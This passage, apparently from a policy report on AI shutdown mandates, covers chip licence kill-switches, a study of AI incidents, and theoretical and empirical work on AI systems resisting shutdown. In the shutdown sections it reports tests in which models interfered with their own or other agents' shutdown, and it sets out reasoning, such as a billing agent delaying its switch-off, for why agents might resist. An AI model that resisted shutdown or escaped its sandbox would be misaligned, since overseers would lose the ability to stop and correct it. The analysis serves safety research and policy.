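An owner can't reuse an old licence, because the block requires a signature on a new number each time. An attacker usually needs only one hole in a computer system's defences, but to defeat this design they would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits those blocks control.

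The blocks would take up little room on a chip. Petrie estimates that each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million. That is 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip.

However, the design is slow as an emergency stop. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't disable legitimate users' chips. A regulator who refused to renew a licence would have to wait days for the chip to stop, and an agent can do a lot of harm in that time. The owner might also make the allowance last longer by running the chip slowly, since the allowance is measured in operations rather than hours.

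With shorter licences, chips would stop sooner, but users would be more exposed to an interruption in supply. The allowance also resets to zero whenever a chip loses power, so a data centre would need new licences to resume work after a blackout.

In the hospital chain example, withholding licences would eventually stop the 150 sessions in the machine room, which neither the developer nor the cloud partner can reach. It would also stop everything else on those chips. The design is better suited to stolen chips and secret data centres, and Petrie's main aim is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Someone who wants to run a single copy of an open-weight model may need only a few chips.

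Other proposals also use licences that run out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that either shut down or continue at reduced capacity once they have used up their licensed amount of work. One scheme that Ansari reviews would cut a chip's performance to 1 per cent of normal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents such licensing as a "pause button" that governments could use after the chips are in place.

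A version in firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, could arrive sooner. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) estimated that existing chips might support it within a year if they had three fairly common security features, which the H100 appears to have. In his later paper, he warned that a sophisticated physical attack might defeat a firmware version by exploiting a single weak point.

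Ansari puts embedded off-switches in the category "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop controls of this kind, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If work began in 2027, the controls would be widespread between about 2032 and 2035. Older chips without them would remain in use for some time after that. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) outlines many related controls, with a warning that some may be neither feasible nor desirable.

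### Is the off-switch a security hole?

Chip makers object that an off-switch would be a security hole, because whoever gained control of it could disable other people's computers. Attackers have targeted safety equipment before. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to shut the plant down safely. According to Perez, the investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

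Petrie accepts that the security blocks must not become a way to disable legitimate chips, steal data or alter calculations, and he proposes several defences. To guard against theft of the signing key, several independent parties would have to cooperate to issue a licence, and different batches of chips would use different keys. Backups in several places would guard against destruction of the keys. If the network failed, owners could request and receive licences by satellite or on storage devices carried by hand. Inspectors could look for hidden back doors by auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips.

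A thief with the signing key could not switch off chips, because the design has no "off" command. The thief could only issue licences, which would keep chips running against a regulator's wishes. The greater danger to ordinary users is that someone prevents them from getting new licences. Petrie's backups and long licences are reasonable protection against accidents and short attacks.

They protect much less well against an authoriser that misuses its power. If every party has to sign, any one of them can eventually stop all the chips by refusing. A majority rule removes that veto, but a majority could still cut off a country it disliked. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because many states would not accept a switch that gave a rival such leverage. Proposals to share the power among several countries exist only in outline.

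For the next few years, then, legislators would do better to rely on cloud providers. Ansari rates their power to suspend accounts or withhold chips as usable now, and providers already do both in ordinary business. But customers can move to a provider in a less strict country, and providers cannot cut off companies that own their chips.

### What has stopped harmful AI in practice

Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, which found few technical cut-offs among the recorded stops, also covers what was missing when nothing stopped a system. The second version of his paper, from October 2026, begins with 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He used 80 of them to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently sorted the other 1,400. Perez removed 187 of these because AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

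For each incident, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements using rules he had set in advance, and decided the disputed cases about agents and physical harm himself. He defined a stop strictly. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez didn't count this as a stop because the harm was already over.

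By that definition, nothing stopped the system in 972 cases, or about 80 per cent. In 340 of these, somebody had a usable way to stop it but didn't use it. In the other 632, stopping it was possible in principle, but something necessary was missing. Perez found no incident in which stopping the system would have been impossible even in principle.

The missing element was legal or institutional in 506 of the 632 cases and technical in 126. A typical example of the first group is COMPAS, a program that estimated for American courts how likely defendants were to reoffend. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and suspending it, even after researchers had documented its errors and racial skew.

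The balance is reversed for physical harm, where the gap was legal in only 13 of 64 cases, and for agentic systems, where it was legal in only 5 of 35. This seems to support the engineers who doubt that anyone can reliably stop an AI agent.

Perez's findings are weak evidence about frontier models because Perez counts driverless cars and patrolling robots as agents. Of the 30 agentic cases with a technical gap, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. The missing technology was also not necessarily an off switch. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the car's cameras failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The car needed a way to detect the danger in time, which is a different problem from halting a model on a company's own servers.

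The legal figure is uncertain too. The two models' answers on whether a stop was feasible matched in only 60 per cent of incidents, and there is no measure of how often they matched on whether the gap was legal or technical. Perez also classified all deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, reasoning that the main things missing were a duty to remove them and a remedy that works across borders. He acknowledges that reliably screening such content before publication isn't technically feasible, so another researcher might classify many of these cases as technical.

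Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed, and changed the coding in five. Because he chose difficult cases, the error rate in the whole database may well be lower. He reports that the gap between 506 and 126 is too large for the remaining errors to reverse, apart from the rule about deepfakes.

The more autonomous systems were stopped more often, in 32 per cent of incidents compared with 18 per cent for systems that were not agentic. This may be because many of them were vehicles, which regulators can take off the road. In 2021, for instance, California suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars, but no comparable permit exists for an AI billing agent.

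The study supports different remedies for different systems. Where a program can already be stopped, as with COMPAS, a law has to give someone the authority and the duty to stop it. For agents, Perez recommends requiring whoever controls each point of interruption to maintain a working stop there. He found only two incidents in which a system resisted being stopped, so there is little evidence on whether such stops would work against an agent that tried to evade them.

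## Whether a capable AI system will let itself be switched off

Few recorded incidents involve an AI system resisting shutdown, so most reasoning about resistance is theoretical. Some researchers argue that capable systems will tend to keep themselves running, and others have proposed designs to remove that tendency. A legislator needs to know whether any of these designs is reliable enough to base a shutdown mandate on.

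### A reason to stay on

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves unless their designers explicitly counteract this. A system that is off can do nothing more towards its goal or, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Staying on therefore helps with almost any goal, even if the system has no survival instinct.

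Suppose a hospital's AI billing agent has one goal, to get as many claims paid as possible by the end of the month, and a clerk plans to switch it off on the 20th. If the agent knows this and can delay the shutdown, it will get more claims paid by doing so.

This reason determines what the agent does only if the agent pursues its goal fairly consistently, knows that a shutdown is coming, and can gain more than it loses by preventing it. Its goals, taken together, must also favour staying on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) focuses on this last condition. An agent may have many goals, one of which may be to respect what people want. If the billing agent gives the clerk's instructions more weight than ten days of claims, it will stop on the 20th.

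Thorstad focuses mainly on human extinction and similar catastrophes. He points out that a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an agent might have, so showing that an agent would still resist shutdown in that case requires strong assumptions. His argument is less reassuring for a shutdown mandate, which must also cover much smaller dangers. For example, an agent could corrupt a hospital's accounts without setting back most of its other goals.

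Some researchers have counted possible goals to try to show that most favour staying on. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that training settles an agent's goals only for situations that came up in training. They treat all goals that fit the training equally well as equally likely. They construct a new situation in which one option leads to shutdown and others let the agent continue. For any goal that favours shutdown, swapping the values of two outcomes gives an equally likely goal that favours staying on. With enough ways to continue, nearly all the possible goals favour staying on.

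Thorstad rejects the assumption that these goals are equally likely, because leading models apply what they have learned to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one, even if its training included no albino snakes. In response to an earlier argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects that facts about most possible goals reveal little about how a particular agent will behave.

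These objections are convincing against the claim that every capable system will resist shutdown. But a system that single-mindedly pursues one goal could still resist, and a developer may not know whether it has built such a system.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine does better by leaving its off switch alone. In the game, a robot considering an action can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

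Suppose the robot estimates that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows which value is correct.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the action if it is good and switches the robot off if it is bad. The robot gains 4 by waiting, which is the average harm the human's veto prevents (0.4 × 10).

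The same reasoning works for other numbers. Let U be the value of the action to the human. Acting yields the average of U, and switching off yields 0. Waiting yields the average of max(U, 0), since the human chooses whichever of U and 0 is larger. This can't be lower than the average of U or 0, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

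The result depends on the robot being uncertain. If it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting yields 9.8 and waiting yields 9.9, so the advantage of waiting falls to 0.1, and at complete certainty it disappears. The game also assumes that waiting does the human no harm. If the delay lowered the human's payoff by 0.2, the robot that is 99 per cent sure would do better to act.

The other assumption is that the human is rational, meaning they stop the robot exactly when the action is bad. The robot has a reason to wait only if the human's choice carries information about the action. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would yield only 1, and the robot would do better to act. A fallible human can also remove the incentive to wait. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot may lack that incentive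 even with a rational human if the two have different information.

The main objection is that the game assumes a robot that cares only about what is good for the human. Developers would have to build such a robot and then keep it uncertain about what people want as it learned more about them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that with an imperfect human, the robot will stay under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the human wants. Standard neural networks instead produce a single best estimate.

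### Learning to ignore interruptions

A system could also learn from experience to avoid being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). The robot can sort boxes inside or fetch boxes from outside, and fetching earns more reward. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. Trips outside therefore earn less than its designers intended, and the robot may learn to stay indoors.

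Orseau and Armstrong call a system *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't permanently distort what it learns. Such a system comes to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it has no reason to prevent interruptions or seek them. To achieve this, they treat an interruption as a temporary override of the system's actions. A robot, for example, might follow a substitute policy of going back inside, while its task appears unchanged.

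Whether this works depends on the learning algorithm. Suppose a completed trip earns 10 points, an interrupted trip earns none, and sorting boxes for the same length of time earns 6.

The Q-learning algorithm estimates the value of going outside on the assumption that the robot will then take the best available action, which is to carry in a box. The estimate therefore settles at 10 even if someone interrupts half the trips, and the robot keeps going outside.

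Another standard algorithm, Sarsa, bases its estimate on the action the robot actually takes next, even when a person forces that action. Its estimate settles at 5, less than the 6 points for sorting, so the robot stays inside.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. They can make Sarsa safely interruptible with a small change, updating the estimate during an interruption with an action the robot would have chosen for itself. They also prove that an idealised agent, able to learn in any deterministic world that a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible. No real computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent system must resist shutdown.

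The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite environment in which the robot can get from any situation to any other. The robot also needs enough uninterrupted time to explore, so the button must sometimes have no effect early in training. Its reliability can rise towards 100 per cent later. This is a problem for an emergency stop, which has to work the first time.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to today's models. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether designers can easily make all algorithms safely interruptible, and mentioned policy search, which adjusts a system's behaviour directly, as a doubtful case. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy gradient, a policy search method that developers also use to train language models, as not safely interruptible without changes. Language models can also learn about off switches from text, but the theorems only cover what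 a system learns from being interrupted itself.

Orseau and Armstrong say that scheduled shutdowns may require a different approach. If a system will be off from 2 a.m. to 3 a.m. every night, its operator wants it to prepare by leaving its work in good order. A system that behaves as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to do this.

### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out the conflict between usefulness and shutdown more generally. He asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents satisfying some seemingly harmless conditions will often fail to meet these demands.

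In plain words, the conditions for the first theorem are:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It favours a higher chance of the outcome it prefers.
- It doesn't mind if a gamble swaps one prize for another that it values equally.
- It plans by first predicting what it would choose later.
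- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

The first theorem is that such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without the press, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen afterwards.

This result does not apply to an agent with no preference about whether it is shut down. The second theorem is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Suppose an agent can rank every pair of outcomes and values shutdown exactly as much as a day's work worth 50 points. It will try to prevent shutdown if the next day's work is worth 51 points, and it will try to press the shutdown button itself if the work is worth 49.

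The third theorem is about patience, the weight an agent gives to later rewards. An earlier abstract of *The Shutdown Problem* summarises it as a trade-off, in which more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button. Suppose an agent will earn 1 point at every future step if it stays on. If each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward by 10 per cent, the agent would give up as many as 9 points now to stay on. If the reduction is only 1 per cent, it would give up as many as 99. This is a problem because developers want agents that can work patiently on long projects.

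Thorstad's main objection is that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. A request is evidence that something may be wrong, which an agent that cares about people would take into account. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Such an agent violates the last condition on the list because it cares whether it has defied a request.

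This is a good reason to doubt that the theorem applies to every useful agent. But it helps only if developers have already made the agent care about people's wishes. Thornley argues that training an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button would be difficult. Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this particular aversion only if the agent were otherwise inclined to ignore requests to shut down. They therefore disagree about what ordinary training produces, and the theorem can't settle that.

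### Preferences with gaps

Thornley proposes building agents that can't rank every pair of outcomes. A person may have no preference between becoming a nurse and becoming a teacher, and still have none if the teaching job pays £100 more. That person doesn't value the two careers exactly equally, because then the extra £100 would make them prefer teaching. Philosophers call such preferences *incomplete*.

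Thornley's agent would prefer one course of events to another only if both lasted equally long. A billing agent of this kind would prefer completing five claims in an hour to completing four. It would have no preference between an hour's work and a day's work, so it would have no reason to give anything up to keep working longer.

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid. The agents could make the game longer by moving onto a particular square. The researchers wanted each agent to be equally likely to end up with a short or a long game, and to collect as many coins as possible in either. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

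The researchers measured the first of these, *neutrality*, with the formula −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two possible lengths, the score is 1 if the agent is equally likely to get either, and 0 if it always gets the longer game. They measured *usefulness* by comparing the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length.

Thorstad objects that neutrality can make an agent much less useful in the ordinary sense. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An ordinary agent would always make the game longer and collect 100 coins. A neutral agent would do so only half the time and collect 50.5 on average, yet it would still get a perfect score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness. They acknowledge that their measure differs from the everyday meaning of the word.

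Thorstad calls this loss a *safety tax*. It could affect ordinary tasks. For example, a cleaning robot with such preferences might have no reason to return to its charger before its battery ran out. The loss may be acceptable for an agent that could do great harm, but it would be hard to justify for a cleaning robot. Success on a small grid is also only weak evidence that the method would work on a frontier model.

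### A stop command with absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues propose that the stop command should take priority over everything else a robot does. They first consider a robot that adds the value of obeying the command to the value of its task. Whatever value is assigned to obedience, a sufficiently valuable task will outweigh it. If obeying is worth 1,000 points, the robot will complete a task worth 1,001 instead of stopping.

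Their solution is to rank the robot's options *lexicographically*, the way a dictionary orders words. "Azure" comes before "baby" because of the first letter, and later letters matter only if the first ones are the same. The robot would likewise compare its options first by whether they obey the command, and consider the task only to choose between equally obedient options. Mathematicians call such a ranking *non-Archimedean* because no amount of the lesser good can outweigh the greater one.

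The priority a robot gives to being off has to depend on what the human says, because a robot that always valued being off above everything else would switch itself off at the first opportunity.

The main difficulty is getting a model to learn this ranking, which Benavoli and colleagues admit is a simple idea but hard to learn from preference data. Such data usually consists of people's choices between pairs of answers. A developer can collect only a finite number of these choices, and they will always be consistent with a robot that gives obedience a very high but limited value. That robot would obey until it met a task valuable enough to outweigh the command.

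Giving obedience absolute priority could also cause problems under uncertainty. A robot that must maximise its chance of obeying before it considers anything else would put a precaution that raises this chance by one in a million ahead of all its useful work. For example, it might spend all its time checking that its off switch was connected.

### A system that seeks its own shutdown

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, suggests making shutdown the system's main goal. Its second goal would be useful work, which it would pursue only if it couldn't achieve shutdown. A high enough level of capability would trigger the shutdown, which he compares to a safety valve opening when the pressure gets too high.

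The system would run inside two nested *sandboxes*, or restricted computing environments. Designers would make the outer sandbox as strong as possible. They would make the inner one weak, so that any ability they considered dangerous would be enough to escape it. A button between the two would shut the system down.

For example, designers worried about a system gaining unrestricted internet access could create a public web page that shuts the system down after a single visit, and tell the system about it. Without that access, the system would continue its work. If it gained access, visiting the page would be the quickest way to achieve its main goal of being shut down.

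Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous system, provided that four assumptions hold:

- For every dangerous level of ability, a lower level is enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
- Developers try out a system between these two levels, and finish evaluating it, before they build a more powerful one.
- That system immediately leaves the inner sandbox and presses the button.
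- Developers then stop building more powerful systems.

If all four assumptions are true, a system that switches itself off will always come before a dangerous one, and the developers will go no further. Conitzer calls the assumptions rather strong and says he aims to show how hard it is to make the design foolproof.

The third assumption is especially doubtful, because developers can't directly install a goal. A prompt is only one influence on what a language model does. If its training has taught it to complete every task, it might postpone the shutdown until it has finished its other work. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way the design could fail. A system rewarded for steps towards shutdown might come to value the steps themselves, and stay on to keep taking them.

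The fourth assumption is about how people will respond when a system switches itself off. A company whose product keeps doing this has a reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. A law could help by requiring the company to report and explain each shutdown before restarting the system. Even then, a hospital might depend on a system for years before the system reaches the button and shuts itself down.

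### Stopping a system without its cooperation

The proofs behind these designs concern idealised agents, and Cullen and colleagues tested theirs on a grid, so a regulator couldn't certify a frontier model on this evidence.

Some frontier models have interfered with shutdown in controlled tests. One study, reported by Financial Express, found interference in 38.3 per cent of runs with several agents. In more realistic software tasks, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that models failed to stop in only 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases.

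These figures aren't directly comparable because the higher one measures interference with another agent's shutdown, while the lower ones count any failure to stop, even without tampering. Thorstad also warns against reading too much into earlier experiments, since the most comprehensive one involved no significant harm, and clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in a follow-up with three models.

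The rates are low partly because the models could check that a request was genuine. When the models had no such check, Biyani and colleagues found rates of 23 to 48 per cent for three of the seven on one set of tasks. The models most willing to obey genuine requests also tended to be the easiest to stop with a fake one. A company that asks its agents to stop should therefore give them a reliable way to verify who is asking.

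Even a low rate of failure to shut down is too high if nothing else can stop the system. If 1 per cent of a hospital chain's 1,000 AI billing sessions did not stop when asked, ten would keep changing claims. The sessions might also fail together, since many run the same model.

A shutdown mandate therefore has to rely on controls outside the model, such as its credentials, servers and power supply, rather than on the model's cooperation. The model must not be able to change those controls. Perez would also give authorities an emergency power to order a stop at the infrastructure level.

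*Human Control* (2023) treats an agent's decision to obey a shutdown command and the shutdown itself as separate events. An agent may obey while other agents it has created keep running. A human command may also shut a system down directly, whatever the system decides, and a mandate should require this kind of shutdown.

None of the four abilities that the AI Kill Switch Act would require of a company depends on the model's agreement. The bill also makes interference with a shutdown a ground for an order. This is a sensible use of evidence about a model's behaviour, since resistance is a warning sign even when the outside controls work.

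Inspectors should test the outside controls separately from the model's willingness to stop. If a model stops when asked, the inspector learns only that it didn't resist that time. The inspector would learn more by cutting the model off without asking, and by checking that its credentials don't give it access to the shutdown controls.

A cooperative agent is still easier to bring to a safe state, because it can tidy up its own work. In routine cases, a company could ask the agent to stop, then cut it off if it is still running a minute later. If the agent might use that minute to do harm, the company should cut it off immediately and have a clerk sort out the unfinished claims.

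## What opaque systems find that experts do not

Controls outside a model, such as revoking its credentials, work whether or not anyone understands the model. Some critics still fear that shutdown rules would forbid opaque systems, so it matters what these systems can find and how people can detect the systems' errors.

### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, gave three reasons why people cannot follow an algorithm. Its owner may keep it secret, the reader may lack the technical training to understand it, or it may be so complex that even the engineers who built it cannot follow its reasoning.

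In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Publishing the proof would end the secrecy, but most people would still lack the training to read it.

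A month earlier, OpenAI had published a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, found it "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

A court can hire an expert to explain a published method, but this doesn't help much when the experts are baffled too.

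People sometimes need only training to understand what looks hopelessly complex. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had mastered the game by playing against itself. They presented the concepts to four leading grandmasters through example positions, and all four got better at solving such positions. Although the sample was very small, the result suggests that at least some of what AlphaZero had learned was new to people but not too hard for them to learn.

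### How a network finds an unnamed pattern

An expert usually looks for a few named signs. A neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, can combine many faint signs that would each be useless alone.

A prediction can be accurate even when there is no single sign that an expert could point to. Suppose 100 features can appear in a photograph of the eye, each present in 55 per cent of women and 45 per cent of men. Guessing a person's sex from one feature is right only 55 per cent of the time. But if the features are independent, counting all 100 and guessing "woman" when more than half are present is right about 84 per cent of the time. With 400 features, this rises to about 98 per cent. Real features are not fully independent, so combining them helps less.

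Eye doctors did not think they could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the back of the eye. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on 13,025 others. Given photographs from a random man and a random woman, the networks identified which was which 97 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

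The networks also estimated age to within about 3.3 years on average, while guessing the average age for everyone would have been off by about 7 years. But their estimates of long-term blood sugar were only slightly better than guessing the average. Their AUC for predicting heart attacks and similar events within five years was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for an existing risk calculator, and the test group included only 150 such events.

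Poplin and colleagues mapped the regions of the eye that most influenced each prediction. Ophthalmologists examined 100 images without knowing what the model was predicting. For sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. That is a useful clue, but it doesn't reveal how the disc differs between men and women. The maps also came from smaller, less accurate networks than the ones that produced the main results.

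*Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reports similar success in predicting sex, with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.95. The pattern therefore seems to be real. Researchers could confirm it because they already knew each patient's sex, which also means the prediction has little practical use.

### Race in X-rays

Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) showed in *Reading Race* that standard neural networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists cannot reliably do. They used the race that patients reported for themselves and treated it as a social rather than biological category. They also tested the networks at hospitals that had supplied none of the training images, and tried to rule out simple explanations.

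| Information used | AUC for identifying Black patients |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the hospitals used in training | 0.95–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from other hospitals | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans from other hospitals | 0.87–0.90 |
| Chest X-rays with bone density features removed | 0.94–0.96 |
| Patients' diseases alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Body mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |

Differences in weight or disease explain very little of the networks' ability to identify race. The networks could still identify it when the researchers cropped or degraded the images, so the information seems to be spread throughout each image.

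More worryingly, a network trained only to detect disease had also learned information about race. The researchers froze that network, replaced its last layer and trained the new layer to predict race, which it did with an AUC of 0.86. A medical model could therefore use race in its decisions even if nobody trained it to.

Banerjee and colleagues warn that if a model misdiagnosed every Black patient, radiologists looking at the same images would not be able to tell. Human oversight that relies on a doctor checking each diagnosis against the images would therefore be of little use. A hospital could still detect the problem by comparing the model's error rates across racial groups, which requires good records but no understanding of how the model works.

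### Real patterns, wrong conclusions

Acting on accurate predictions can be dangerous. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a 1990s American project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

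Another program, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients who also had asthma were less likely to die. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that sent them home because of the model's prediction would have removed the care that lowered their risk.

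The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody had noticed. More testing on past patients would not have exposed the error, because asthma patients really had died less often. Data from other hospitals would probably not have helped either if those hospitals also gave asthma patients extra care. The researchers found the error because one program produced the pattern as a written rule, and doctors recognised it as absurd.

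John Zech and colleagues found a different kind of error in 2018, using about 158,000 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network on images from two of them, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health, to detect pneumonia. The network's AUC was 0.93 on new images from the same two places but only 0.82 on images from Indiana.

About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could identify which of the two sources an image came from almost perfectly, partly from incidental details such as the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without considering their lungs, would have produced an AUC of 0.86.

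A test at an outside hospital exposed the problem here. The retinal study is weaker in this respect because its test patients came from the same two sources as its training data.

### Discovery and justification

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that opacity does little harm when scientists use a neural network only to find ideas. He relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the *context of discovery*, which is how someone arrives at an idea, and the *context of justification*, which is how they show that it is true. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, as long as the experiment that confirms it is sound.

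One of his examples concerns mathematical knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometry and an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. They then measured how strongly each input affected the prediction error and found that three inputs mattered most.

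They used these to formulate a conjecture, found exceptions to it, and revised it into a theorem. For every knot K of a large class called hyperbolic knots,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

where σ is the signature, c is a constant, and slope, vol and inj describe the knot's geometry. The theorem has an ordinary proof that does not mention the network, so a reader can accept it without trusting the network at all.

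The antibiotic halicin is a similar case from biology. In 2020, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues trained a network on 2,335 molecules they had tested against *E. coli*. They then used it to rank about 6,000 compounds, most of which other researchers had studied for use as drugs. They tested the 99 most promising, and 51 stopped the bacteria from growing. One was halicin, a former diabetes drug candidate whose structure is unlike that of ordinary antibiotics. It also cleared infections in mice. The evidence that halicin works comes from these experiments, since the researchers used the network's ranking only to choose which compounds to test.

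Duede's other example is less convincing. A network predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the leading theory. Duede explains that researchers compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation. But in 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's AUC using a model with two adjustable numbers, while the network had more than 13,000. Their result suggests that geophysicists hadn't needed an opaque network to find the pattern. It doesn't refute Duede's argument, because geophysicists still have to test the improved theory separately.

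Duede accepts that opacity is a serious problem when people treat a network's output as the final result, as in a medical diagnosis. He thinks past accuracy alone is usually not enough justification in science.

When a hospital's opaque billing model flags a claim and a clerk checks it against the patient's records, the flag is only a lead, and a wrong one wastes a few minutes. The same model's output becomes the decision if an agent resubmits the claim without that check.

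### Proofs that nobody understands

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. Duede's distinction is harder to apply to these manuscripts because the model produced both the ideas and the proofs.

A day later the company withdrew three of the manuscripts. A mistaken plus or minus sign had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 others. OpenAI says an internal audit found the error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

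Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The check works even if nobody trusts the model or understands the proof. But only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version by late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but is concerned about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked.

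Even a successful Lean check may not apply to the proof that people are reading. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen demonstrate this with school algebra in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). They gave a chatbot the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a false proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the expression is 1. When they asked the chatbot to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and the Lean version passed the check even though the written proof was wrong.

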